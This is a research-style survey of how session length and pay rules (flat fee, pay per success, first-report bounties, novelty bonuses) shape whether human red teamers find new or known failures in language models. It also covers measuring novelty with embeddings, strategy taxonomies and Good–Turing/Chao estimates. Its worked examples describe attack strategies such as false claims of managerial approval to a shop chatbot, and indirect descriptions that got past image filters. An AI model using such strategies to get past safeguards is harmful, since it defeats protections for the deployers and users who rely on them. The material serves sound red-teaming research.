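# How time limits and pay affect whether human red teamers find new or known failures in language models

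## What red teamers look for and how their time and pay are set

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail to find its faults. When the system is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red teamers mostly write messages to it and look for replies that its developer would not want it to give. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, trace the term to military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security adopted the term, then AI developers did, and its meaning became less precise. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and industry practice and found that the term's precise meaning was still in question. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from the hacker convention DEF CON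 that most people there used the term to mean testing a model by prompting it.

An attack is one attempt to make the model misbehave, whether through a single message or a long conversation. A campaign is an organised round of attacks on a particular model or system. The organisers must decide how long each person works and what they are paid for. Either decision could lead people towards well-known attacks or untried ones, but the direction and strength of each effect remain open questions.

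### Who takes part and what they hand in

Crowdworkers supplied one of the early large collections of attacks. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 of them, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid online tasks. Many hobbyists began attacking models when ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking models around that time. Their jobs ranged from research scientist to inventory keeper at a cannabis farm, and their main motives were curiosity and fun. They posted successful attacks on social media, where a few prolific collectors built libraries of attacks that the models' developers consulted.

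Other campaigns hire professionals. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence for AI agents, used seven expert red teamers supplied by a specialist company. Subject experts bring knowledge of the field in which a model might do damage. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions scientists who examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Personal experience can also count as expertise. The twenty participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) were targets of the stereotypes they tried to draw out of the model. Other red teamers test models as part of their regular job. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on accounts from 17 practitioners in China, including in-house testers, outsourced testers, staff of independent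 testing companies and university researchers.

Red teamers usually submit a record of the conversation with some notes. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, these submissions commonly include the prompt, the model's reply, the category of the problem, a rating of the risk and the reasons for that rating. Some organisers ask for more. DEF CON's 2024 event defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model ought to behave, and CSET noted that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. Language models answer partly at random, so a single bad reply may be a fluke. Running the same input many times shows whether it is, but takes time the tester could have spent trying something else.

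### What can be new about a finding

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders but has no authority to grant discounts. A red teamer tells the bot that a manager has approved 20 per cent off, and the bot applies the discount.

The harm is an unauthorised discount, which costs the shop money. The attack strategy, a general method that attacks on any topic can share, is to claim that somebody with authority has already agreed. The wording is the message itself. Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the red teamer writes "head office" instead of "a manager", only the wording is new. If a colleague gets the same discount with a hard-luck story, the strategy is new and the harm is old. If the claim of a manager's approval persuades the bot to reveal another customer's address, an old strategy has produced a new harm. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming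 with people and AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes between an issue (such as hate speech), examples of the issue, and the attacks that elicit them.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which the model misbehaves, such as the shop's bot accepting unverified claims of approval. If red teamers win twenty discounts with twenty phrasings of the manager story, most people would count twenty failures but only one failure mode. The hard-luck story is harder to classify. An engineer would probably call it a second failure mode, because making the bot check approvals wouldn't stop it. An accountant might disagree, because they see only discounts that should not have gone through. So a count of "new failures" means little until someone decides what counts as one failure.

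Calling a failure new also means little without saying whom it is new to. A failure mode is known if it is already in a stated reference set, and novel if it is absent from that set when the red teamer reports it. The manager story may be new to a tester who thought of it independently, even though a colleague has already reported it. It may also be new to the whole campaign but already posted on a public forum.

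Researchers use different reference sets to judge whether a finding is new. In two experiments that Walter (2026) reports with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, novelty is measured against what other participants in the same experimental group have already drawn out of the model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns attacks generated by software, uses a curated set of starting examples, the patterns in public benchmarks, and the known families of attack. A well-known trick from the internet could therefore count as new by Walter's standard if nobody in the group had used it yet, but not by the other. Novelty also depends on when it is judged. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an automated attacker trained against GPT models, describes one of its attacks as "independently novel"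 at the time of discovery, so other people may have found it since.

### How long they work

A time budget is the working time that a red teamer is given or can spare. For crowdworkers, it is measured in minutes. Anthropic's workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, and the median times in Walter's two experiments were 34 and 37 minutes, including the instructions and a comprehension check. In the 45-minute sessions on stereotypes, twenty people made 82 attacks, of which 52 succeeded. Each person made about four attacks, since an average attack took nearly seven exchanges with the model.

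Expert red teaming takes hours or days. The seven professionals in *Render Before Reading* spent 144 hours in total, about twenty each, at a cost of roughly $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, about twenty an hour, and 386 worked against at least one model. Their pace was several times that of the stereotype sessions because they submitted reusable templates, while the testers in those sessions held conversations. An hour of red teaming is therefore a poor unit for comparing campaigns.

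Competitions run for weeks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan, a company that also stages a recurring red teaming contest. But most of the attacks can come early. *APort Vault* (2026) reports on a contest to trick an AI payment agent into sending money where it should not, which ran from March to August 2026 and received 97.7 per cent of its attacks in the first week. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that published exercises with human testers lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks and paid from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work.

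Red teamers also partly decide for themselves how many attempts to make. The 127 remote workers in *IH-Challenge* (2026) made about 33 attempts per task against an ordinary model and 52 against a version trained to resist them. Despite the extra attempts, they succeeded on 12 per cent of tasks against the trained version, compared with 36 per cent against the ordinary model.

### What the money rewards

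A pay rule is the formula that turns a red teamer's results into money, points or rank. The simplest is a flat fee per session or hour, such as the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid the small part of its red team recruited through the freelance site Upwork. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so fast workers earn more per hour than thorough ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which used workers from both sites, notes that the Mechanical Turk pay structure "incentivized quicker conversations".

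Under pay per success, red teamers earn money when they get the model to misbehave. *IH-Challenge* added a bounty, usually $510 for a group of 17 workers, to be shared among those who succeeded. If the bounty is split equally, each worker gets $30 when everyone breaks the model, but one person who succeeds alone gets the full $510, so workers earn the most by succeeding where others fail. *APort Vault* instead offered $500, $1,000 or $5,000 depending on the level of difficulty, and nobody beat the top level during the event.

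Prizes by rank reward people for doing better than others. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis of open contests in general, compares a single prize of $1,000 with a split of $600 and $400 between the top two. It also points out that a contestant paid a fixed bonus for every accepted improvement can cut one improvement into ten and collect nine extra bonuses. A red teamer paid a fixed sum per report could similarly file the manager story and the head-office story separately.

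Bug bounties, which companies have long used for ordinary software, reward the first person to report a fault. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) restates an economic model of such programmes by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In their model, expert researchers search for the same severe bugs, the cost of searching rises with the square of the effort, and only the first to report a bug earns the bounty. A novelty bonus is less all-or-nothing because part of the pay depends on how different a finding is from earlier ones. In the treatment arm of Walter's experiments, the bonus rose with both the severity of the language model's output and its distance from what the group had already found.

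The rules differ most in how they treat repetition. Suppose that one tester has reported the manager story to the shop, and a second tester now submits it in other words:

| Pay rule | What the shop pays for | What the reworded manager story earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | The session or the hour | The same as any other use of the time |
| Pay per task | Each finished conversation | Full pay |
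| Pay per success | Each discount obtained | Full pay, if the trick still works |
| Prize by rank | A high place on the scoreboard | Points, unless the scoring excludes repeats |
| Reward for the first report | The first report of each fault | Nothing |
| Novelty bonus | Difference from earlier findings, usually combined with success | Little or no bonus |

### Why a campaign may want both kinds of finding

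Paying testers to repeat known attacks can be useful. Once the shop has repaired its bot, somebody has to try the manager story again, in several wordings, to see whether the repair holds. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) sets out a two-stage routine in which testers first explore for failures and the organisation then turns some of the successful attacks into regression tests, which it can run again after every change. Microsoft did something similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), it used examples from its weekly exploratory sprints as seeds for large measurement datasets. Old attacks can also be used to compare models. When the researchers behind GPT-Red replayed a stored set of its attacks against successive GPT models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Known attacks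 also matter because people who mean harm may not bother to invent new ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

A stock of old attacks, however, covers only the faults that somebody has already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice in its replies. This was a new harm, and OpenAI later built evaluations for it. Red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E found a new way to cause a familiar harm, using a category of indirect descriptions that got past the existing defences against sexually explicit pictures. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) notes that safety benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, so they cannot be relied on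 when a model acquires a new ability. Some failures appear only in rare situations, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how a tester should begin to look for them. One practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described red teaming as a hard exploration problem.

The right mixture depends on the stage of the work. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using a model without its safeguards for an open-ended search for new risks, and adding the safeguards when red teamers are trying to get round them. Automation also changes the balance. On a set of test scenarios for which people had also written attacks, GPT-Red achieved a substantially higher attack success rate (the fraction of attacks that produce the targeted misbehaviour) than the human red teamers. Its developers still expect that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that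 it has not covered. If software can repeat and vary known attacks cheaply, paid human time is most valuable when it is used to find failures those attacks do not reveal.

### What kind of evidence could settle the question

The cleanest test would randomly assign red teamers to different time budgets or pay rules, give them the same model and instructions, and count the known and novel failure modes each group found. Walter's experiments, with 1,075 participants, come close to this for one pay rule, the novelty bonus. Experiments on other creative work have varied pay and deadlines more widely, but their participants were not attacking language models. With automated attackers, researchers can switch a reward for novelty on or off, but software does not get tired or need income.

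Records of real campaigns are more plentiful but harder to interpret. Campaigns that pay well also tend to attract skilled people, give them more time and test stronger models, so pay or any of these other factors could explain a high count of original attacks. Campaigns that differ in pay will usually differ in their instructions too, which can also affect results. In simulations with automated attackers, Feffer and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the instructions changed how often attacks succeeded.

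## How novelty and coverage are measured

Coverage is the share of possible failure modes, or of those on a given list, that a campaign has found. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail, so researchers instead measure how much texts differ, sort attacks into categories, estimate how many failure modes remain unfound, or count successes per hour or per dollar. A pay rule may look good on one of these measures and bad on another, even in the same campaign.

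### Distance between texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, their working paper on the two experiments that paid people for novelty, used an OpenAI model that turns each message into 1,536 numbers. They then defined the novelty of a text x as its distance from the nearest earlier text:

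novelty(x) = the smallest d(x, y) over all earlier texts y

When novelty is measured as a message's smallest distance from any earlier message, an exact copy of an earlier message scores zero, however much it differs from the rest. If the first messages are all about politics, a later message about sports scores high.

Scores tend to fall as the pool of earlier texts grows, because each added text either shortens the distance to the nearest neighbour or leaves it unchanged. If texts are scattered at random along a line one metre long, a new one lands on average about 5 centimetres from its nearest neighbour when there are already 10 texts, and about half a centimetre away when there are 100. The distance also shrinks in a space with many dimensions, but more slowly. A tester paid by this score would therefore usually earn more for submitting an idea early than for submitting the same idea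 later.

Rehse and colleagues dealt with this drift in three ways. They used permutation tests, which reshuffle the group labels many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. They repeated the comparison on only the last 5, 10 and 15 per cent of outputs, by which point one more text hardly changes the pool. They also fitted trends that accounted for each output's place in the order. For campaigns of different lengths, it is simpler to score them against the same fixed reference set.

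A harder problem is that embeddings pick up a message's topic more readily than its method. Suppose the earlier messages to the shop's chatbot all use the manager story to get a discount. A message that uses the same story to get another customer's address will probably score high for novelty, although the strategy is old. If a message instead asks for a discount with the hard-luck story, which is a new strategy, its embedding will probably be close to the earlier ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that variety in embeddings does not necessarily bring varied attack styles or risk categories. Variety in embeddings does not guarantee a wide range of topics either. *RedTopic* (2025) describes an automated attacker that was trained to vary its wording and sentence meanings but still covered few topics.

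Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, held the topic constant by comparing only attacks written for the same forbidden request. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) measures how much the changes made to a starting prompt differ from one another, which removes some of the effect of the starting topic. Both methods suit software that works from a set list of requests, but they are harder to use with people who choose their own topics, as the participants in Rehse and colleagues' experiments did.

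The length of attacks also affects the distances between them. Before any training, Tava found average distances of 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of attack pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. If people with more time write longer messages, their attacks could look more alike even when their ideas are just as varied.

To describe a whole set of texts, Rehse and colleagues calculated its centroid, the average position of all its embeddings, and then the mean distance of the texts from that point. This measure doesn't depend on the order in which the texts arrived, but it can be higher for a repetitive set than for a varied one. For example, if a campaign consists of two attacks repeated equally often, one at 0 on a line and the other at 10, the centroid is 5 and the mean distance from it is 5. If the attacks are instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, the mean distance falls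 to 2.5, although the set is far more varied.

Counting clusters avoids that mistake, but the count depends on the similarity threshold chosen. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups successful attacks whose similarity passes a set threshold and reports the number of groups as "unique attacks". Tava counted attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.95, and noted that paraphrases built on a single template can fall below that threshold.

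### Lists of strategies and harms

People can also read the attacks and sort them into a list of strategies or harms. Coverage is then the share of entries on the list with at least one success. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) did this for 48 master's students in Rome, who attacked an Italian language model in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the conversations with seven families of strategy. Every family had at least 11 successes, so coverage was complete, but 51 per cent of the conversations used one family, impersonation and fictional scenarios. A family found once adds as much to coverage as one found a hundred times, so coverage needs to be read alongside each family's share of the conversations.

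Measured coverage also depends on how finely the list of categories is divided. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a list with four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms. Its attacks cover all eight categories but not all seventeen mechanisms. The organisers' instructions also affect coverage. Feffer and colleagues call coverage of risks "a design decision rather than a discovery", since a campaign that did not test for a harm cannot show that the harm is absent.

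The main weakness of a list for measuring novelty is that it predates any new strategy. A coder may put an attack that fits no entry into an "other" category, like the one in Anthropic's 2022 data set, where ten different new strategies would count as one. Or the coder may assign it to the nearest existing entry, so the count misses that it was new. Tava's software gave each successful attack the label of the closest of seven short descriptions, or "Other" if none was close enough. In the three periods of training for which Tava pooled the labels, none of more than 6,000 successes was labeled "Other". Either the attacker invented nothing outside the seven families, or the cutoff was too loose to detect new strategies. It is safest for someone to read the attacks labeled "other", and a sample of the rest, before reporting how many strategies were new.

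Combinations of techniques cause a similar difficulty. A tester who first combines two old techniques has arguably found something new, but a list of single techniques has no place for it. Most of the conversations in Rome carried several labels, and Giarrusso and colleagues found that the most effective pair of techniques worked in 6 of the 20 conversations that used it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) handles overlap by breaking each attack into components and calculating an "effective" number of attacks, which shrinks as they share more components. Four equally successful attacks count as four if they have no components in common, two if they form two pairs of identical attacks, and one if they are all the same.

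Sorting also requires judgement, so researchers check whether different coders reach the same answer. The usual statistic is kappa, κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is how often the coders agree and Pe is how often they would agree by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people judging whether attacks had worked reached a kappa of 0.86. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, two coders agreed on the main class of attack 79 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.75, but they agreed much less on some other questions.

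Percentage agreement can overstate how reliable coding is, because coders sometimes agree by chance. The two coders in *Agents of Chaos* agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether evidence of an attack was present, but kappa was only 0.28. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 84 per cent of the time. The coders also differed over what to count when coding safeguards, where one produced 412 records and the other 218, of which only 172 matched. Such disagreement is serious for a study of novelty, because splitting one failure into two adds a failure that is wrongly counted as new.

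Software can sort attacks cheaply, but the evidence so far suggests it is not yet reliable. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their list of techniques and asked it to identify those used in 91 successful conversations. It found about a quarter of the technique families that human coders had marked. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted attacks into categories. Their overall agreement was low (kappa = 0.053), although agreement within individual categories was much higher. Rehse and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their participants' strategies, so the differences in strategy between their groups depend partly on its labels.

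### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from their interviews, and stopped once further conversations were adding little. Ecologists can estimate how many species a sample has missed, mainly from how many species appear in it only once or twice. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing in which programs feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other programs to see what happens. In red teaming, each successful attack can be treated as an individual animal and each strategy as a species.

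Let n be the number of successes and f₁ the number of strategies that appear exactly once among them. The chance that the next success uses a new strategy is roughly f₁/n, which is called the Good–Turing estimate. The estimate is reasonable because, if you set aside each success in turn, its strategy is missing from the others in exactly f₁ of the n cases.

Chao's estimate of the total number of strategies, found and unfound, is S + f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number of distinct strategies found, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. If all strategies are equally easy to find and each appears λ times on average, the Poisson distribution gives the expected numbers found zero times, once and twice in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Under that ratio, f₁²/(2f₂) estimates the number not yet found. In practice some strategies are harder to find than others, so more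 are missing than the formula suggests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore describes Chao's estimate as a lower bound.

Here are two imaginary campaigns with 100 successes each:

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies seen (S) | 12 | 20 |
| Seen once (f₁) | 4 | 10 |
| Seen twice (f₂) | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that the next success is new | 4% | 10% |
| Estimated total | 12 + 16/4 = 16 | 20 + 100/10 = 30 |
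| Share of that total already found | 75% | 67% |

Campaign B found more strategies, yet it has covered a smaller share of its estimated total. Its testers can expect a new strategy after about ten more successes, compared with 25 in campaign A. (Böhme multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n, which changes the totals only to 15.96 and 29.9.)

With numbers this small, one decision by a coder can change the result. If a coder moves one attack in campaign A from a strategy seen twice to a common one, f₁ becomes 5, f₂ becomes 1, and the estimated total rises from 16 to 24.5. If instead two of the four strategies seen once turn out to be false alarms, the total drops to 11. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes that Good–Turing estimates are right on average but have extremely high variance. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), which tests such estimates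 on small samples of answers from a language model, reports that Chao's estimate overshoots when used to predict how many new kinds will appear in a limited number of further draws.

Both formulas assume that successes are independent and that each strategy's chance of appearing stays about the same throughout. Testers who copy one another break these assumptions. Suppose the organisers of campaign B post every success on a shared board, and testers then copy eight of the ten strategies seen once, succeeding three times with each. The campaign now has 124 successes and the same 20 strategies, but f₁ has fallen from 10 to 2. The estimated chance that the next success uses a new strategy falls from 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent, and the estimated total number of strategies falls from 30 to 20.4. The campaign looks almost finished, although the copied successes give no information about how many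 strategies remain to be found.

Paying only for the first report of each failure makes strategies look rarer than they are, because testers have no reason to submit repeats. The number of strategies seen once (f₁) rises and the number seen twice (f₂) falls. If every one of the n submissions uses a different strategy, f₁/n is 100 per cent and Chao's formula divides by zero. Differences in these estimates between pay rules may therefore partly reflect what people choose to submit. Organisers can reduce the problem by logging every attempt instead of relying on reports. They can also count how many testers used each strategy, so that one person repeating a strategy forty times counts once. Neither step corrects for testers copying each other.

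Böhme faced a similar difficulty because the fuzzer he studied learned from its discoveries, which changed its odds of making more. He found that the estimates still improved as the sample grew. But ten minutes into one run, the method predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 72 per cent of the program's statements by the fifteen-minute mark, and it reached 83 per cent. Red teamers who find a productive idea could cause a similar underestimate.

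Böhme also points out that the estimates apply only to what a particular tester can reach. Campaign A's total of 16 applies to those people working under those conditions. If they had another day, or a reason to try more difficult strategies, the total itself might change.

Campaigns of different sizes need one more step, since 300 successes will usually include more strategies than 100 even if the testers are equally inventive. The simplest method, which ecologists call rarefaction, is to draw 100 successes at random from the larger campaign many times and average the number of strategies in each draw. Another is to compare the campaigns at the same level of completeness, measured by the estimated chance that the next success will use a known strategy. That chance is 96 per cent for campaign A and 90 per cent for campaign B. A third method is to project the smaller campaign forwards. By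 a formula that Böhme gives, 100 more successes would add about six new strategies in campaign B and two or three in campaign A. He cites advice from ecology not to project beyond twice the original sample size.

Random draws discard the order of events, which a study of time budgets needs. To find out whether a fourth hour is worth paying for, organisers have to plot new strategies against hours worked. They also have to keep the number of people constant, because twenty testers working for half an hour each bring more starting ideas than two testers working for five hours each.

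### Success rates, hours and money

Most campaigns report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which can rise while coverage falls. Suppose the shop's testers succeed in 20 of 100 attempts in the first week, using ten strategies. In the second week they succeed in 60 of 100 attempts, using three strategies and almost always the manager story. Their success rate has tripled even though they used fewer strategies.

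Tava recorded something similar in attack software rewarded only for success. Over three training runs, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt worked rose from 4 per cent or less to between 58 and 85 per cent. The average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 37 to 39 per cent, or by 28 to 32 per cent when Tava compared attacks of similar length. One family of strategies grew from 14 per cent of successes early in training to 63 per cent at the end. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so a single early measurement would have wrongly suggested that training increased variety. People may not behave like this software, but the example shows that success is a bad proxy for coverage.

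The success rate also depends on how many tries testers make at each task. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a prompt that works 1 per cent of the time. If it is sent 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent. They also sent 160 requests to one older model 50 times each, with no attack strategy, and 83 per cent of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. A longer session gives testers more tries, so the share of tasks they complete can rise even if they think of nothing new.

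The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between campaigns. In two campaigns described earlier, the seven professionals hired to test a defence for AI agents succeeded with 13 per cent of their attacks, while the twenty people drawing out stereotypes succeeded with 63 per cent. But the stereotype testers held long conversations, so they had only about 9 successes per 100 messages. Per hour, the two groups were much closer, at 2.7 successes for the professionals and 3.5 for the stereotype testers. None of these figures shows how many different failure modes the testers found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a better measure for that purpose, because it counts only unique, confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time.

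The number of hours spent red teaming can be uncertain when people work from home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates hours for Anthropic's bounty programme from logged activity and a survey, and cautions that people may have overstated their time.

A budget holder will probably want to know the cost per finding. The professionals' $20,000 works out to about $52 per successful attack, or $2,000 per strategy if those attacks used only ten strategies. The cost also depends on which payments are counted. Rehse and colleagues plotted novelty-weighted harm against the bonuses they had paid, which leaves out the fixed fee that everyone received. In their first experiment, they multiplied the novelty group's bonus by a score between 0 and 1, so the payment rule itself partly explains why that group's harm cost less.

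Time to first success measures speed, but averaging it only over the people who succeeded is misleading. Suppose ten testers have an hour each. Five succeed after 10 minutes and five never do, so the average is 10 minutes. In another group, all ten succeed after 20 minutes. The second group did better, though its average is worse. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded by each point in the budget and taking the area under the curve. In this example, the area is 25 minutes for the first group and 40 for the second, which is the average time left at the first success, counting testers who never succeed as having none.

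A first success will often be a well-known attack, since people can try those without inventing anything. For a study of novelty, the time to the first failure outside a fixed reference set would be more useful, with the same allowance for testers who never find one.

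## Why short sessions and pay per success favour known attacks

A red teamer who has an attack strategy that often works can keep using it or look for another. Economists call using a familiar method exploitation and trying an unfamiliar one exploration. Exploration takes time immediately and any reward comes later, so its value depends on how much of the session is left and what the organisers pay for.

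### A worked example

Suppose the shop pays testers the same amount for every unauthorised discount they get from its chatbot. The manager story takes 5 minutes a try and works 40 per cent of the time. Testers can instead spend 30 minutes searching for a new strategy, with a 20 per cent chance of finding one. The new strategy would also take 5 minutes a try, but would work 90 per cent of the time. The numbers will be different in real campaigns, but testers will face the same trade-off.

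The manager story produces 0.4/5 = 0.08 successes a minute, or 0.08T in a session of T minutes. The new strategy would produce 0.9/5 = 0.18 a minute. Testers who search have a 20 per cent chance of working at this higher rate afterwards and otherwise go back to the manager story, so after the search they average 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.1 successes a minute, or 0.1(T − 30) in total. This is more than 0.08T only if the session lasts over 150 minutes.

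| Length of session | Successes with the manager story only | Average successes after searching first | Bonus per new strategy that makes searching pay, in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.4 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 minutes | 4.8 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 120 minutes | 9.6 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 150 minutes | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 240 minutes | 19.2 | 21.0 | 0 |

In a one-hour session, searching reduces a tester's successes by 1.8 on average. Even a successful search adds little, because the new strategy yields 5.4 successes in the remaining half-hour, compared with 4.8 from a full hour of the manager story. Only one search in five would earn a bonus for a new strategy, so for testers to earn the same on average whether or not they search, the bonus must be worth 1.8/0.2 = 9 successes, or $90 if each discount pays $10. The shop then gives up nine repeat discounts for each new strategy, which is probably a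 good trade because its engineers learn very little from a tenth discount obtained with the same story.

The break-even point also depends on how well the known strategy works. If it produces k successes a minute, a new strategy would produce n, and a search takes s minutes and succeeds with probability p, searching pays when

T > s × (1 + k / (p(n − k)))

If the shop improves its bot so that the manager story works only 20 per cent of the time, the break-even point drops from 150 minutes to about 73. The repair might also make new strategies harder to find, but even if it halved the chance of a successful search, the break-even point would still fall, to about 116 minutes. Blocking known attacks before a campaign starts can therefore partly replace a novelty bonus.

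Longer sessions encourage testers to search for new strategies, but only until they find one. Under pay per success, a tester whose strategy works 90 per cent of the time earns nothing extra by finding another that is equally good. Suppose the shop can afford ten hours of testing. If it ran two five-hour sessions, each tester would have reason to search up to five times, stopping at the first find, and together they would find about 1.3 new strategies on average. If it ran ten one-hour sessions and a bonus persuaded each tester to search once, they would find two on average, provided their finds did not overlap.

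Drug companies face a related choice. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, argue that a company with one experiment will pick the most promising approach, while a company with several will spread them across approaches, because experiments that share an approach can all fail together. They examined 49,866 early-stage drug projects and found that companies tried a wider variety of biological targets in markets where the average company ran more projects. However, companies with a single project were more likely to try a target new to the field. Similarly, a campaign of many short sessions may attract ideas that a few long-serving testers would not have.

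### When only the first report earns money

Suppose the shop now pays only for the first report of each success. In a one-hour session with N testers, all but one use the manager story. They keep getting the same discounts, so each success with that story has a 1/N chance of being the first report. The remaining tester is the only one with the new strategy, so every success with it earns money.

If the remaining tester also uses the manager story, the expected number of paid successes is 4.8/N. Searching gives a 20 per cent chance of 5.4 paid successes and an 80 per cent chance of returning to the manager story for the last half-hour, which produces 2.4 successes to share with the others:

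0.2 × 5.4 + 0.8 × 2.4/N = 1.08 + 1.92/N

With two testers, the manager story brings in more paid successes than searching does (2.4 versus 2.04). With three, searching brings in more (1.72 versus 1.6).

This result overstates what searching earns, because it assumes that a tester who returns to the manager story after half an hour is as likely to be first as those who have used it all along. If those late successes earn nothing, searching pays better only when there are five or more testers. The result also assumes that everyone else uses the manager story. If everyone else searches instead, a tester who uses it has no competition for the first half-hour. First-report pay may therefore lead some testers to search and others to stay with the known attack.

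A stricter rule would pay once for the manager story, however many discounts testers get with it. After the first report, they could earn more only by searching for another attack or leaving for other work. Even under the milder rule, a tester in a group of three earns about $17 an hour at $10 per paid success, compared with $48 when every success is paid. The shop might have to raise the reward or add a flat fee to keep testers.

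Records of software bounties suggest that these problems are real. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites a study in which a surge of researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic led to a disproportionate rise in duplicate valid reports, which reduced the expected reward for good work. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. With each bug researchers found, the chance of finding another fell faster than the reward rose. Researchers tended to move to newly launched programmes, where easier bugs were still available.

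In the example, more competitors encourage searching because they reduce the value of the manager story but not the value of a new strategy. This is not always so. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), the original version of the bounty model described earlier, experts all compete for the same bugs, and each puts in less effort as the number of competitors rises.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows how this can happen when one prize goes to the best result. If contestants can make unlimited tries, each stops on reaching a result in the top Nc/W of possible results, where N is the number of contestants, c the cost of a try and W the prize. With a $1,000 prize and $10 tries, five contestants would each hold out for a result in the top 5 per cent, which takes 20 tries on average, while twenty contestants would settle for the top 20 per cent, which takes about five. If the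 rules limit the number of tries and each is cheap, a few extra rivals can instead make contestants more selective, but with enough rivals they again settle for less. Adding testers is therefore most likely to encourage exploration when there are many different failures to find.

### Prizes for speed

Now suppose there is one prize, for the first tester to get any discount. Someone who searches for half an hour while two others use the manager story will almost certainly be too late. The two others make 12 tries in that time, and the chance that all 12 fail is 0.6¹², or about 0.2 per cent. Even with a single rival, the chance that the prize is still available is under 5 per cent. First-report pay also rewards being first, but it leaves money available for other findings.

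Restricting the speed prize to new strategies would remove the advantage of the manager story, but testers would still have a reason to report a minor finding before developing it further. *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) analyses this problem for two scientists. Each can claim credit for a modest result or keep experimenting in the hope of a breakthrough, which may not be possible. The first to stop takes all the credit, so the scientists experiment less than they would if they cooperated.

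In the model, letting the two see each other's results can lengthen the search when breakthroughs are rare, it is very uncertain whether they are possible, and experiments often produce nothing. Red teaming for unknown failures may well meet those conditions, which is a reason to let testers see what others have tried, including failed attempts.

### Paying for late success

A novelty bonus pays for a new strategy as soon as someone finds it. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) considers an employer who can see whether a worker succeeds but not which method the worker used. In each of two periods, the worker can use a conventional method with known odds, try a new one with unknown odds, or make no effort. The new method is less likely to work at first, but if it works, the worker learns that it is better than the conventional one.

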